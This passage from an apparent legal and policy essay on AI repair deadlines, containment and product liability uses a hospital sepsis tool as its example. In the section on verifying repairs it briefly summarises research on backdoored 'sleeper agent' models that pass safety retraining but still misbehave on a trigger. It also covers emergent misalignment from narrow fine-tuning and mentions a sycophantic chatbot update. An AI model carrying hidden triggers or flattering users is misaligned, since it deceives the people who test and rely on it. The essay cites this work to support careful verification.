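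Project Zero's own figures are also encouraging. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) covers 376 flaws that Project Zero reported to software makers from 2019 to 2021 under its 90-day deadline. The makers fixed 351, or 93%. In 2021, fixes took 52 days on average, compared with about 80 days three years earlier, and only one flaw exceeded the deadline and its 14-day grace period. But every flaw had the same deadline, so there is no comparison group, and the makers may have become faster for other reasons.

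Users must install a patch before it protects them, and deadlines seem to have less effect on that step. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA began listing flaws that attackers were exploiting and gave federal agencies a date for fixing each one. Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for insecure systems, studied the results in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024). Half of the listed flaws it found at organisations were gone within 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. This gap partly reflects the greater danger of the listed flaws. Organisations still fixed more than 60% of the listed flaws after CISA's date. Most of these organisations were private and did not have to meet the date. Federal agencies, which did have to, were more likely to be on time.

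These results may not carry over to AI models. Publishing a security flaw puts pressure on the software's maker because attackers can use the details. Attackers don't exploit a model's failure to detect sepsis, so publishing that failure would put pressure on its maker only through embarrassment, lost customers and lawsuits.

The studies also measure when a company released a patch, but a quick patch can be a bad one. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects. Of the fixes they checked by hand, about 7% did not fully fix the vulnerability and nearly 5% damaged the software in some other way. Tight deadlines could make both problems more common, and repairs to AI models can go wrong in more ways.

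### Why a model is harder to repair than code

A programmer can usually fix a faulty line of code without changing the rest. A trained model stores what it has learned across millions or billions of numbers, so there is no single number to correct when a tool misses some patients with sepsis. Retraining changes many of these numbers at once, so it can cause errors in cases the model used to get right.

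In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) call these new errors "negative flips", meaning cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They can occur even when the new model is more accurate overall. Suppose the sepsis tool missed ten of the hospital's 1,000 sepsis patients before the faulty update, and a retrained version also misses ten. The miss rate is back to 1%, but if only four of the missed patients are the same, the retrained version misses six whom the original tool would have caught.

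Such flips also affect the staff. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed in experiments that an update can make an AI system more accurate and still worsen the decisions people make with it. People learn when to trust a system, and the update invalidates some of what they have learned. A nurse who knows that the tool is unreliable for patients on dialysis will double-check those patients, but will not know to check a different group if the repair causes new errors there.

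Repairing a language model carries a further risk, because training on a narrow task can change behaviour that seems unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful answers, including advice to hurt people, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The experiment shows why developers need to test more than the behaviour they meant to change, although no sensible developer would choose that data for a repair.

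The developer may not know the cause of a fault either, as when Anthropic could not reproduce the suspected bug in Sonnet 4. A rollback can still work, but a developer that retrains a model without knowing the cause can't be sure it has removed the fault, even if the metrics improve.

A filter can also hide a fault without fixing it. In 2015 Google Photos labelled pictures of two Black people as gorillas, and Google responded by blocking the label. When the magazine *Wired* tested the app with more than 40,000 images in 2018, the app still could not find a gorilla, a chimpanzee or a monkey. The filter stopped the offensive label, but users could not tell whether the underlying model had improved.

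A repair may itself need approval. Under the AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if it affects compliance and the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment. The system then needs a new assessment, which could take longer than the repair. The Act allows developers to reduce this delay by describing likely changes in advance in the technical documentation. The FDA accepts similar plans for medical devices that use AI.

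### Containing the fault

Because a proper repair takes time, the developer and the hospital need something they can do on the first day. Their main options are:

| Option | Who can usually do it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the previous version | Developer | Requires a working copy; doesn't help if the patients have changed |
| Run both versions and alert if either flags the patient | Developer | More false alarms |
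| Lower the alert threshold | Hospital | More false alarms |
| Stop using the tool for some patients | Hospital | Requires knowing which patients it fails |
| Block or override certain outputs | Either | Can hide the fault |
| Have staff check patients the tool did not flag | Hospital | Takes a lot of staff time |
| Suspend the tool | Either | Loses the tool's benefits |

Rollback is the best choice after a bad update because the old version has a known record, but it can reopen a security hole that the update closed. The parties can also combine measures. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions the day before it started the full rollback.

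If the patients have changed, the old version is no better than the new one, and the hospital has to choose between lowering the alert threshold, which causes more false alarms, and having nurses check patients themselves. Suppose one in 50 of its patients develops sepsis. The fault causes one extra missed case for every 100 patients with sepsis, or one for every 5,000 patients overall. At ten minutes per patient, nurses would spend more than 800 hours finding that one case. Lowering the threshold would probably take less staff time, up to the point where staff start ignoring the alerts.

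deVadoss works out when it makes sense to hand cases back to people. If a faulty system fails at rate p₁, and staff fail at the lower rate p₂ but cost an extra f per case, switching to staff is worthwhile only if f is smaller than p₁ − p₂. The cost f is measured in failures, so f = 0.1 means that ten cases handled by staff cost as much as one failure. In one simulation, the failure rate jumped to 20% halfway through 2,000 cases, while staff failed 1% of the time. Switching to staff after an alarm cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41. But at f = 0.2, just above the break-even point of 0.19, the total cost was slightly higher than if the faulty system had kept running.

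A regulator that counts only failures would favour the switch in every such case. This is often right in medicine, because a missed case of sepsis can be fatal and f is tiny by comparison. It is less obviously right for a tool that sorts customer emails. The comparison also assumes that staff do better than the faulty tool. If they do not, the hospital should contain the fault another way.

### Verifying the repair

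The developer should not be the only judge of whether its repair has worked. It wants the deadline to stop running, and it usually lacks the diagnoses. A convincing check has four parts:

1. Run the repaired version on the patients whom the faulty version missed.
2. Run it on similar patients whose records the developer has never seen.
3. Run it on patients whom the older version caught, and count the new misses.
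4. Watch it in use for long enough to confirm that the miss rate has fallen.

The first check is necessary but weak, because a model can learn the test cases without losing the fault. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) demonstrated an extreme version of this in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to misbehave when a certain marker appeared in the prompt, then looked for other prompts that provoked the same behaviour and trained the models to stop. The models behaved well on those prompts but still misbehaved when the marker appeared. A developer that did not know about the marker would have concluded that the repair had worked.

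Repeated attempts make it more likely that an unacceptable system will pass. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing such a system. If the developer submits it ten times, and each test uses new cases, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A deadline encourages repeated attempts, since a developer that is running out of time has a strong incentive to make a small change and try again.

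One remedy is to make each test stricter than the last. The tester allows a 2.5% chance of a false pass on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half as much again on each later one, so the total chance of a false pass stays below 5% however often the developer tries. But the tests soon become impractical. To show that its miss rate is below 1%, a tool must detect sepsis in all of 368 patients who have it on the first attempt, and in all of 988 on the tenth. A good tool with a true miss rate of 0.5% would pass the first test 16% of the time and the tenth less than 1% of the time.

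deVadoss simulated this rule and two others over 24 rounds of withdrawal and retesting. In each round the system had a 70% chance of being good, with a failure rate of 2%. Otherwise it failed 5% of the time, exactly at the limit. Each test used 400 cases.

| Rule for retests | Good systems that pass | Runs with at least one false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Same test every time | 94% | 23% |
| Halve the permitted error each time | 21% | 1% |
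| Earn back some of the error budget with each pass | 92% | 34% |

The third rule limits the proportion of passes that are false. It suits a regulator that oversees many systems and can tolerate a few mistakes, but it would not reassure the patients of one hospital. For a single repair, it may be better to limit the number of attempts, for instance to two. The developer would then have to test privately first and submit only a version it expected to pass.

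The fourth check takes the longest. Suppose the hospitals want to show that the miss rate has fallen below 2%, with a 5% chance of a false pass and an 80% chance of passing a tool that is back at 1%. They need about 990 patients with sepsis, and the tool passes if it misses no more than 12. Five hospitals pooling their cases would need ten weeks to see that many patients, and the example hospital alone would need a year. Both are longer than a 60-day repair window.

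The parties should treat a repair as provisional at first. Testing the repaired version on stored records can show within days whether it catches the right patients, and the 60-day repair window could pause once the version passes this test. If it then performs badly in live use, the window should resume where it stopped, so that a failed repair does not give the developer another 60 days.

### Fixed and flexible deadlines

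A fixed deadline, such as 60 days, is easy to apply. A flexible standard such as "within a reasonable time" can fit each fault, but the parties learn how long that is only after a dispute. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that detailed rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they are worthwhile for situations that occur often. Faulty updates to hosted models are common enough to justify a fixed deadline, but unusual faults with unknown causes may not be.

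The right deadline for a repair varies widely with the cause of the problem and the number of hospitals supplying data. After a faulty update, the developer may need only a few days to restore the old version and a few weeks to correct the new one. If the patient population has changed, the developer has to collect new cases before it can retrain the system. Suppose it needs 1,000 recent patients with sepsis. A developer with 100 hospitals that all share their diagnoses has them in about four days, plus the time doctors take to confirm each case. A developer with five hospitals waits ten weeks, and then another ten for a check in live use. The second developer could not meet a 30-day limit that would be generous for the first.

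The deadline for containing a fault should depend on how serious the harm is and whether it can be undone. The difficulty of a repair should affect only the deadline for completing it, because a patient suffers the same injury whether the fault is easy or hard to fix. A scheme along these lines might set the following limits. The periods are illustrative, though 60 days matches the FDA guidance and the vehicle rule.

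| Harm | Example | Contain within | Repair within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe and irreversible | Missed sepsis | 2 days | 30 days |
| Serious but reversible | A loan wrongly refused | 7 days | 60 days |
| Minor | A chatbot that keeps mentioning goblins | No limit | The next planned update |

The developer could ask for more time to repair, but only while containment was working. It would have to apply before the deadline and give its reasons, since it knows the difficulty best and has an incentive to exaggerate it. Under American vehicle law, the government can similarly extend the 60-day repair period for good cause if it publishes the reason before the period ends.

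The AI Act sets more flexible deadlines for some systems. Under Article 75c, when the AI Office finds that a system breaks the Act, it sets a "reasonable period" for compliance. This applies mainly to companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it, and it does not cover medical devices. The AI Office can add a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. A daily penalty gives a developer that has already missed the deadline more reason to hurry than a single deadline would.

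## How long the developer stays liable

A repair deadline does not determine who compensates people injured before the repair. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, will soon keep the developer strictly liable for as long as it controls the product. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the first published text, which said "after 9 December" and would have left products launched on that day outside both directives.

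A sepsis tool launched in 2025 therefore stays under the old rules, even if its developer installs a faulty update in 2027. But if that update is so large that it counts as a substantial modification, the law treats the tool as a new product and the new rules apply. The rest of this example assumes the tool reached the market in January 2027.

### Control instead of the date of sale

Under Article 4, a manufacturer controls a product if it changes the product itself, authorises or consents to a change by someone else, or is merely able to supply updates. The last condition is much broader than the others, since a developer that has not changed its sepsis tool for a year still controls it if it could send an update.

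Control matters first in deciding whether a product is defective. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including when the product reached the market or, if the manufacturer kept control after that, when that control ended. The law firm Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) calls this the end of the "factory gate principle" for digital products. The developer of a hosted tool keeps control until it shuts the tool down, so a court would presumably assess the tool as it was when the patient was injured.

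Control also limits the developer's defences. Article 11 keeps the old rule that a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. But the manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect comes from any of the following and the cause was within its control:

- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
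- a related digital service, such as live traffic data for a navigation system
- a substantial modification.

How much this helps a patient depends on why the tool got worse.

| Cause of the higher miss rate | Can the developer argue that the defect arose later? |
|---|---|
| The developer installs a faulty update | No |
| The tool keeps learning and gets worse | Probably not |
| The hospital picks a bad alert threshold | Perhaps, if the developer did not authorise or consent to it |
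| The patients change | Unsettled |

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) argues that a learning system's later learning usually follows from its design, and so happens under the manufacturer's control. Recital 32 in the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) supports this view, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

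The threshold is harder to classify. A developer that lets hospitals choose any value between 10 and 40 has arguably consented to all of them. But under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to the connection of another product merely by making it technically possible, and the developer could argue the same about a settings menu. The patient could reply that the tool was defective from the start because its instructions allowed a dangerous setting. If the court agrees, the hospital's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, because Article 13 does not allow liability to be reduced for the acts of third parties.

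When the mix of patients changes but the software does not, an injured patient would have to argue that the developer failed to supply an update needed for safety, in this case a retrained model. The wording of Article 11 is wide enough to cover this, but recital 51 discusses missing updates almost entirely in terms of cybersecurity, so the developer could argue that the exception covers security patches and not retraining. No court has decided the point, but the patient probably has the better argument, because a recital helps to interpret an article but cannot narrow its plain wording.

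### Whether a missed patient proves a defect

The developer does not have to pay for every patient its tool misses. The European Law Institute stresses that a product must be as safe as the public may expect, which is less than perfectly safe. It leaves national courts to decide whether a system that examines tissue must be free from error. A sepsis tool faces a fairly strict test because its whole purpose is to prevent harm. For such products, courts must consider any failure to do so, and the preamble gives the smoke alarm as an example.

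Under Article 7, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists, whether the better one came earlier or later. The patient therefore could not establish that the updated tool is defective just by showing that the previous version missed half as many people. The patient would need further evidence, such as a declared miss rate of 1% in the instructions.

Breaches of the AI Act can fill that gap once its duties on high-risk systems apply. Freshfields expects breaches of the Act's accuracy rules to count directly, because those rules concern the product itself. It doubts that a breach of the monitoring duty in Article 72 would count, since a developer can neglect monitoring and still have a safe product. It has the same doubt about risk management, yet it gives a missing risk management system as an example of a breach that would lead a court to presume a defect. Missing logs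 are a clearer case, because recital 46 expressly includes products that lack the means to log their operation as the law requires.

The directive also makes causation easier to prove. In negligence, the chance that the faulty update caused a particular missed diagnosis was exactly half, which is too low for the claim to succeed. Under Article 10, once the patient proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind typical of that defect. Late treatment is the typical result of a tool that misses sepsis. The developer would then have to show that the old version would have missed this patient too, and it needs a working copy of that version to do so. Without one, all twenty patients whom the tool missed in a year could rely on the presumption, although the update added only ten of those misses.

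If proof is excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Under recital 48, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is difficult.

### Who can claim, for what and until when

Only natural persons can be the injured party. The hospital cannot use the directive to recover the cost of nurses rechecking patients, but a health insurer that paid for a patient's treatment may be able to take over that patient's claim. Article 6 covers three kinds of damage:

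- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. In *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, Michot and Kristensen (2026) expect the rule on psychological harm to make more difference in Italy than in Germany, where courts already compensate such harm if it is appreciable and lasts for some time. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the old €500 minimum for property damage disappears.

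The directive does not cover lost money, invasions of privacy or discrimination by themselves, so someone rejected by a faulty hiring tool or refused a loan by a faulty credit tool has no claim under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this limit to AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. Many of the systems on the AI Act's high-risk list mainly cause harms that the directive does not cover, so their victims have to rely on contract, negligence or discrimination law.

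The claim is against the manufacturer, which for AI is usually the developer. The maker of a defective component can be jointly and severally liable with the manufacturer, so a patient could sue both the developer of the sepsis tool and the company whose model it runs on. A hospital that only uses the tool is not liable under the directive. The European Law Institute gives the example of a hospital that uses another company's AI to look for cancer. The AI is the developer's product, but reading its output is part of the hospital's service, and the directive does not cover services.

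To separate products from services, the institute asks who chooses the software, decides when to run it, enters the data and checks the output. The hospital does all four for the sepsis tool, so the tool counts as a product. If the hospital sent its records to an outside company whose own staff ran the software and checked the results, that company would probably be providing a service. A developer might therefore restructure its business to avoid strict liability, at least until the EU's Court of Justice settles how to distinguish products from services. The outside company could still be liable as a manufacturer if it had built the software itself.

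A patient has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Regardless of that deadline, the right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge, unless the patient has already sued.

The ten-year limit conflicts with basing liability on control. Suppose the developer still runs and fully controls the sepsis tool in March 2038, and installs a faulty update. Patients injured by the update have no claim under the directive, because the ten years ended in January 2037. Only a substantial modification restarts the period; smaller updates do not (recital 58). It is also unclear whether a hosted tool reaches the market once or each time a new hospital subscribes. If each subscription counts, patients at a hospital that joined in 2035 would be covered until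 2045, while coverage at the first hospital would still end in 2037.

### Where the directive is already law

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive, and most have been slow. With fewer than four months left, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

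Germany has since joined the first group. According to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), its parliament passed a law in October. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky found that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

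The delay matters to patients because nobody can generally enforce a directive against a private company until it becomes part of national law. An Austrian patient injured in January might have to rely on older law, or sue the state for being late.

The national laws will also differ a little, although the directive is meant to make them uniform. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which could make the rule easier for patients to use. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive allows this. All three writers advise companies on product liability, so they have reason to worry about claimants choosing the country whose law favors them most.

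### No credit for a quick repair

Under the directive, strict liability begins when the defect arises, whether or not the developer has been notified or knows about it, and the developer gets no grace period for repairs. A developer that rolls back the faulty update within two days is still liable to any patient the update injured before then. Waiting 90 days costs the developer more only because the update injures more people.

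The directive also creates no duty to repair, since it does not oblige anyone to provide updates (Recital 51). Under the directive, a developer can leave a known fault in place and pay for the injuries, though this may breach other laws.

A rollback could count against the developer in court. Article 7 lists recalls and other safety measures, including those a company takes on its own initiative, among the circumstances relevant to whether a product is defective. Under Recital 34, however, a recall alone does not create a presumption of a defect. Most developers would still do better to roll back early, since doing so prevents many claims and adds only one piece of evidence against them.

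The directive's closest equivalent to a date of notice is one of its defences. A developer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the developer's control. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so failing to monitor is no excuse. The defence would hardly help with the faulty update, because a comparison on stored records would have revealed the fault. It might help for a short time if an unknown virus changed the symptoms of sepsis. Member states may keep existing exceptions to this defence, and Finland intends to continue excluding it entirely.

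### Hosted models and downloadable weights

All this suits a hosted model, which the developer can correct for every customer at once. A developer can instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. The developer can release a better version and warn users about the old one, but it cannot change or delete copies that people have already downloaded. It usually does not know who has those copies or what they use them for.

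The directive is unclear about whether such a developer has control. Article 4 requires only the ability to "supply" updates, and a developer that can post corrected weights on the same website arguably has it. On that reading, the developer could be liable for a missing update years after release. A court might instead hold that control ended with the download, because the developer can no longer stop the harm. Recital 51 gives some support to this view for updates that users do not install. Either way, the developer stays liable for defects already in the weights at release.

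Many free models may be exempt from the directive, which does not apply to free and open-source software supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". A university that posts a model for other researchers is probably exempt, while a company that charges for one is not. The case of a company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid services is less clear, because the preamble mentions payment and personal data as signs of commercial activity but does not address this strategy. Some licences also restrict who may use the weights or for what purpose, and models released under them may not count as open source.

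Under recital 15, a business that builds a product on an exempt model is liable for the model's defects. The patient can still sue that business, but it may be a small company that cannot easily find or repair a fault in a model it did not train. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) raises the same difficulty for an agent that a business builds on an open model and runs on a cloud provider's computers.

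If publishing weights ended a developer's liability for later defects, a company could avoid responsibility by giving up the ability to make repairs, leaving patients with neither a repair nor a claim against the developer. But if developers were as liable for published weights as for models they still control, they would have to pay for harm they cannot stop, which could discourage them from publishing models that researchers and small companies rely on. A reasonable compromise would be to hold developers of downloadable models liable for faults they could have found before release, and for failing to publish a warning or correction afterwards.

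### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), is stricter about downloadable models. It counts each developer as a manufacturer if it released weights that enabled the deployment that caused the harm, whether or not it could recall the weights. The bill is a template for American state legislatures and makes developers of "frontier" models manufacturers under each state's product liability law. A frontier model is one that can do tasks in at least two areas of human thinking and could cause death, serious injury or comparable harm if it ran without meaningful human control.

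The bill excludes models built and used only for a single, well-defined task, so it doesn't cover the sepsis tool. It would cover a hospital that used a general-purpose chatbot to look for sepsis.

A developer that blames someone else's alteration for harm must prove that the alteration was substantial and caused the harm. Tsalidis puts this burden on the developer because the developer has nearly exclusive access to the training data, test results and controls. The argument is strong for hosted models but weaker for downloaded ones, where only the person who altered the model may have a record of the change.

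To decide whether a model is defective, a court would apply the state's existing law together with a list of factors. Several concern the period after launch:

- whether the developer monitored the model and had ways to receive reports of harm
- whether it had processes for "timely" investigation, mitigation, updating or withdrawal
- whether it retested the model after a material change
- whether people could realistically step in and stop the model.

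The second factor is the closest thing in the bill to a repair window. A court could treat a slow response as evidence of a defect, which the European directive does not allow for. But the bill sets no number of days, and a fast response would not guarantee a defence. The bill also leaves existing doctrine in place, including any rule that judges a defect as of the time of sale. In a state with such a rule, it is hard to see how monitoring after the sale could affect whether the product was defective when sold. A legislature that uses the bill as a template would benefit from adding a sentence on timing, perhaps borrowed from the directive's test of control.

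Unlike the directive, the bill makes deployers jointly and severally liable with developers if the deployers' acts or omissions were a legal cause of the harm. The court then divides the loss according to causation, who contributed to the defect, who had information about the risks, and how close each party was to the harm. The information factor gives a larger share to a developer that sees every customer's error rates than to a hospital that sees only its own. The bill also cancels any contract in which another company promises to cover the developer's liability.

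Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs for six years after release. If they could not produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have counted against them. Six years may be too short for a hosted model that stays in service longer, because the period runs from release.

Other American proposals are similar. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would classify AI systems as products under federal law. A companion bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would impose strict liability for catastrophes that frontier models cause.

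### The case against long liability

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues against relying on such liability. He says many American innovations, from rocket launches to social media, developed with limited exposure to lawsuits. Software developers mostly disclaim liability in their contracts, and Ball fears that exposing them to claims for accidents could stop their industry's growth. Lawsuits also compensate people erratically, since a few receive large awards and many others receive nothing.

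Ball does not expect the current protection to last for AI, and suggests replacing it with contracts that AI systems would negotiate for each use. A florist might get generous cover from the developer, and a hospital much less because its risks are greater. Legislators could set minimum terms, and the contracts could also provide for injured third parties. In return, developers would be shielded from other claims. Ball accepts that this would not work for catastrophes.

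A reader's reply below the essay focuses on those outsiders. An injured bystander has never agreed to anything, so a contract between two companies cannot settle what the bystander is owed. If a careless developer does not pay, the loss stays with the victim, who could have done far less than the developer to prevent it. The sepsis patient is in this position. The developer and the hospital could agree to compensate patients, but a developer shielded by law has little reason to offer much.

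The reply is convincing against a full liability shield, but it supports liability for carelessness rather than strict liability. The case for strict liability depends more on how hard it is for a patient to prove carelessness. Ball's contracts make more sense for losses between the hospital and the developer, which the European directive already leaves to them.

The European Parliament had a similar argument in October 2026, over a separate AI liability proposal that the Commission had withdrawn the year before. The proposal would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to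 pay. But the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, and van Sparrentak's comparison fits the new directive better than the withdrawn proposal, since the directive already covers AI that injures people. Europe still lacks an easier route to compensation for people who lose a job or a loan because of AI.

A different objection is that liability comes too late. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that relying only on liability after the fact to govern frontier AI is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because society depends on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check in advance that developers are investigating and reducing those risks.

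## When liability passes to the deployer

No existing law appears to make a deployer liable simply because a repair deadline has passed. The closest rules deal with people who fail to install an update. How far they support a liability transfer depends on why the repair window lapsed, and there are three possibilities:

- ignored repair: the developer offers a working repair, but the deployer does not install it
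- missing repair: the developer offers nothing in time, and the deployer keeps using a system it knows to be faulty
- impossible repair: nobody can correct the fault, at least for now.

A patient the sepsis tool misses suffers the same injury in all three cases, but the hospital's options differ. A hospital that ignored a repair could have brought the miss rate back to 1% by installing it, while one still waiting for a repair could only have contained the fault or switched the tool off.

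### Ignored repairs

The developer of a hosted tool usually installs repairs for every customer, so the hospital cannot ignore them. The hospital can leave a repair uninstalled if it runs the tool on its own servers or can choose to stay on an older version. It may have a good reason to wait, since a careful hospital will first test the repair for new errors.

The EU's Directive 2019/770, which covers digital content and services that businesses supply to consumers, has the clearest rule. Under *Article 8 Objective requirements for conformity*, the trader must supply the updates needed to keep the product up to standard and tell the consumer about them. For a subscription, this duty lasts as long as the contract. If the consumer does not install an update within a reasonable time, the trader is not liable for a fault that results solely from the missing update. This exemption applies only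 if the trader told the consumer that the update was available and what could happen without it, and if the consumer's failure to install it was not due to poor instructions.

This rule protects the trader against a claim by the person who ignored the update. The sepsis patient neither bought the system nor ignored an update, so the case for releasing the developer from the patient's claim is much weaker.

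Under the UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer pays if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. Section 4 allows the policy to exclude or limit cover for an insured person's own injuries if that person knew, or ought to have known, that a missing update was "safety-critical", meaning that the vehicle is unsafe to use without it. The insurer must still pay victims outside the policy, but can then recover the money from the insured person as far as the policy allows. Under section 3, the insurer pays less if the victim was partly to blame.

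Section 4 has had almost no practical effect so far because it applies only to vehicles on an official list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), which was still empty in May 2026. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in September, but their cars have ordinary private hire licences, so a human driver remains legally responsible even while the software drives (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). Schedule 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) will replace the list with an authorisation system and keep section 4 for authorised vehicles. The law firm HCR Law expects the full framework in 2027 (*Introduction of driverless vehicles*, 2026).

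The European Union's Product Liability Directive mentions uninstalled updates only in its preamble. Under recital 51, a manufacturer should not be liable for the owner's failure to install a safety update that the manufacturer supplied. If the injured person carelessly ignored the update, a court can reduce or refuse compensation.

Whether the sepsis patient has a strict liability claim depends on where the fault came from. If the patient population changed and the hospital ignored a retrained model, the defect is a missing update, so recital 51 would probably release the developer and leave the patient without that claim. If the developer's own faulty update caused the problem, the defect is in software the developer supplied. The developer would then probably stay liable even if the hospital ignored a correction the developer offered, because the hospital's carelessness does not reduce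 what the developer owes the patient.

These rules share three conditions, although only Article 8 spells out all of them.

| Rule | Notice | An available repair | The ability to install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 2019/770, Article 8 | The trader told the consumer about the update and the consequences of not installing it | The trader supplied the update | The consumer had a reasonable time and adequate instructions |
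| Automated and Electric Vehicles Act, section 4 | The insured person knew, or should have known, that the update was safety-critical | Implied, since nobody can fail to install an update that does not exist | Not mentioned |
| Product Liability Directive, recital 51 | Not mentioned | The manufacturer supplied an update meant to keep the product safe | Installation was outside the manufacturer's control |

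The omissions could lead to unfair results. Under section 4, an employee driving a company car could lose insurance cover because an update was not installed, when the employee knew about the update but only the employer could install it.

A rule for AI systems should require all three conditions. A release note listing only "performance improvements" would not give the hospital notice that the current version misses twice as many patients. A repair would not count as available if the hospital had to buy a new product or accept worse contract terms to get it. The hospital would also need enough time to test the repair on stored patient records, perhaps two weeks.

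If the developer meets these conditions and the hospital still does nothing, the hospital should bear the final cost. The British rule on injured outsiders is a better model than releasing the developer from the patient's claim, because the victim is paid first and the companies then settle between themselves who bears the cost.

### Missing repairs

None of these rules supports shifting liability to the deployer when the developer has not offered a repair. According to the preamble to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*, the manufacturer (here, the developer) could be strictly liable if a lack of security updates makes a product unsafe and this causes damage.

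The hospital still bears some responsibility, because it knows about the fault and decides every day whether to keep using the tool. This justifies adding the hospital as a defendant, but it doesn't justify releasing the developer. The developer caused the fault and failed to correct it in time, and releasing the developer would weaken its incentive to fix the fault at all.

Once the window has closed, the hospital's liability should depend on whether it took reasonable steps to contain the fault. Suppose it lowers the alert threshold after the alarm and has nurses check the patients most at risk, bringing the combined miss rate back to 1%. It has then done everything in its power, and the developer's delay should not make it liable. A hospital that carries on as before should not have the same protection.

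Consumer law sometimes makes a business liable for software it cannot repair. *Goods with Digital Elements And The Seller's Updating Obligation* explains that a shop that sells a fitness tracker is liable to the buyer for the tracker's digital part, even if another company supplies it. This is tolerable because the shop can refund the price and claim against its supplier. A hospital that must compensate a patient for brain damage faces a much larger bill, so its right to recover money from the developer matters more.

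Even if the hospital accepted the fault by continuing to use the tool, as a developer might argue, it can accept a risk only for itself, not for its patients. Article 8 of Directive 2019/770 also sets a high standard for such acceptance, even between a trader and its own customer. Before the contract is made, the trader must specifically tell the consumer which characteristic falls short, and the consumer must accept this expressly and separately. Clicking "continue" on a general warning would not be enough.

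### Impossible repairs

A repair deadline cannot help when repair is impossible, which may happen because there are too few cases to retrain the model, nobody understands the fault, or the developer has gone out of business.

If the developer still exists, it can withdraw the tool or narrow its approved use. Suppose the tool cannot recognise sepsis in patients on dialysis. The developer could tell hospitals to stop using it for these patients, and a hospital that ignored this instruction would bear much of the responsibility. But the developer of a hosted tool can also block those patients' records, so a warning alone is a weak excuse. The preamble to the Product Liability Directive states that a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

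If the fault affects all patients but staff working without the tool would miss even more cases, the hospital can reasonably keep using it. The developer would then remain responsible for the defect, and the hospital would be responsible only for comparing the alternatives honestly and repeating the comparison when circumstances change.

If the developer is bankrupt, the hospital may be the only defendant with money. Making it liable for the whole loss protects the patient, but the hospital cannot recover anything from a company that no longer exists. The Product Liability Directive allows member states to use compensation funds when the liable companies are insolvent, but does not require them to. Spreading the loss through a fund would be fairer than making one hospital pay because its supplier failed.

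### Becoming the maker by changing the system

A deployer can also take on the developer's liability by changing the system, whether or not a repair deadline has passed.

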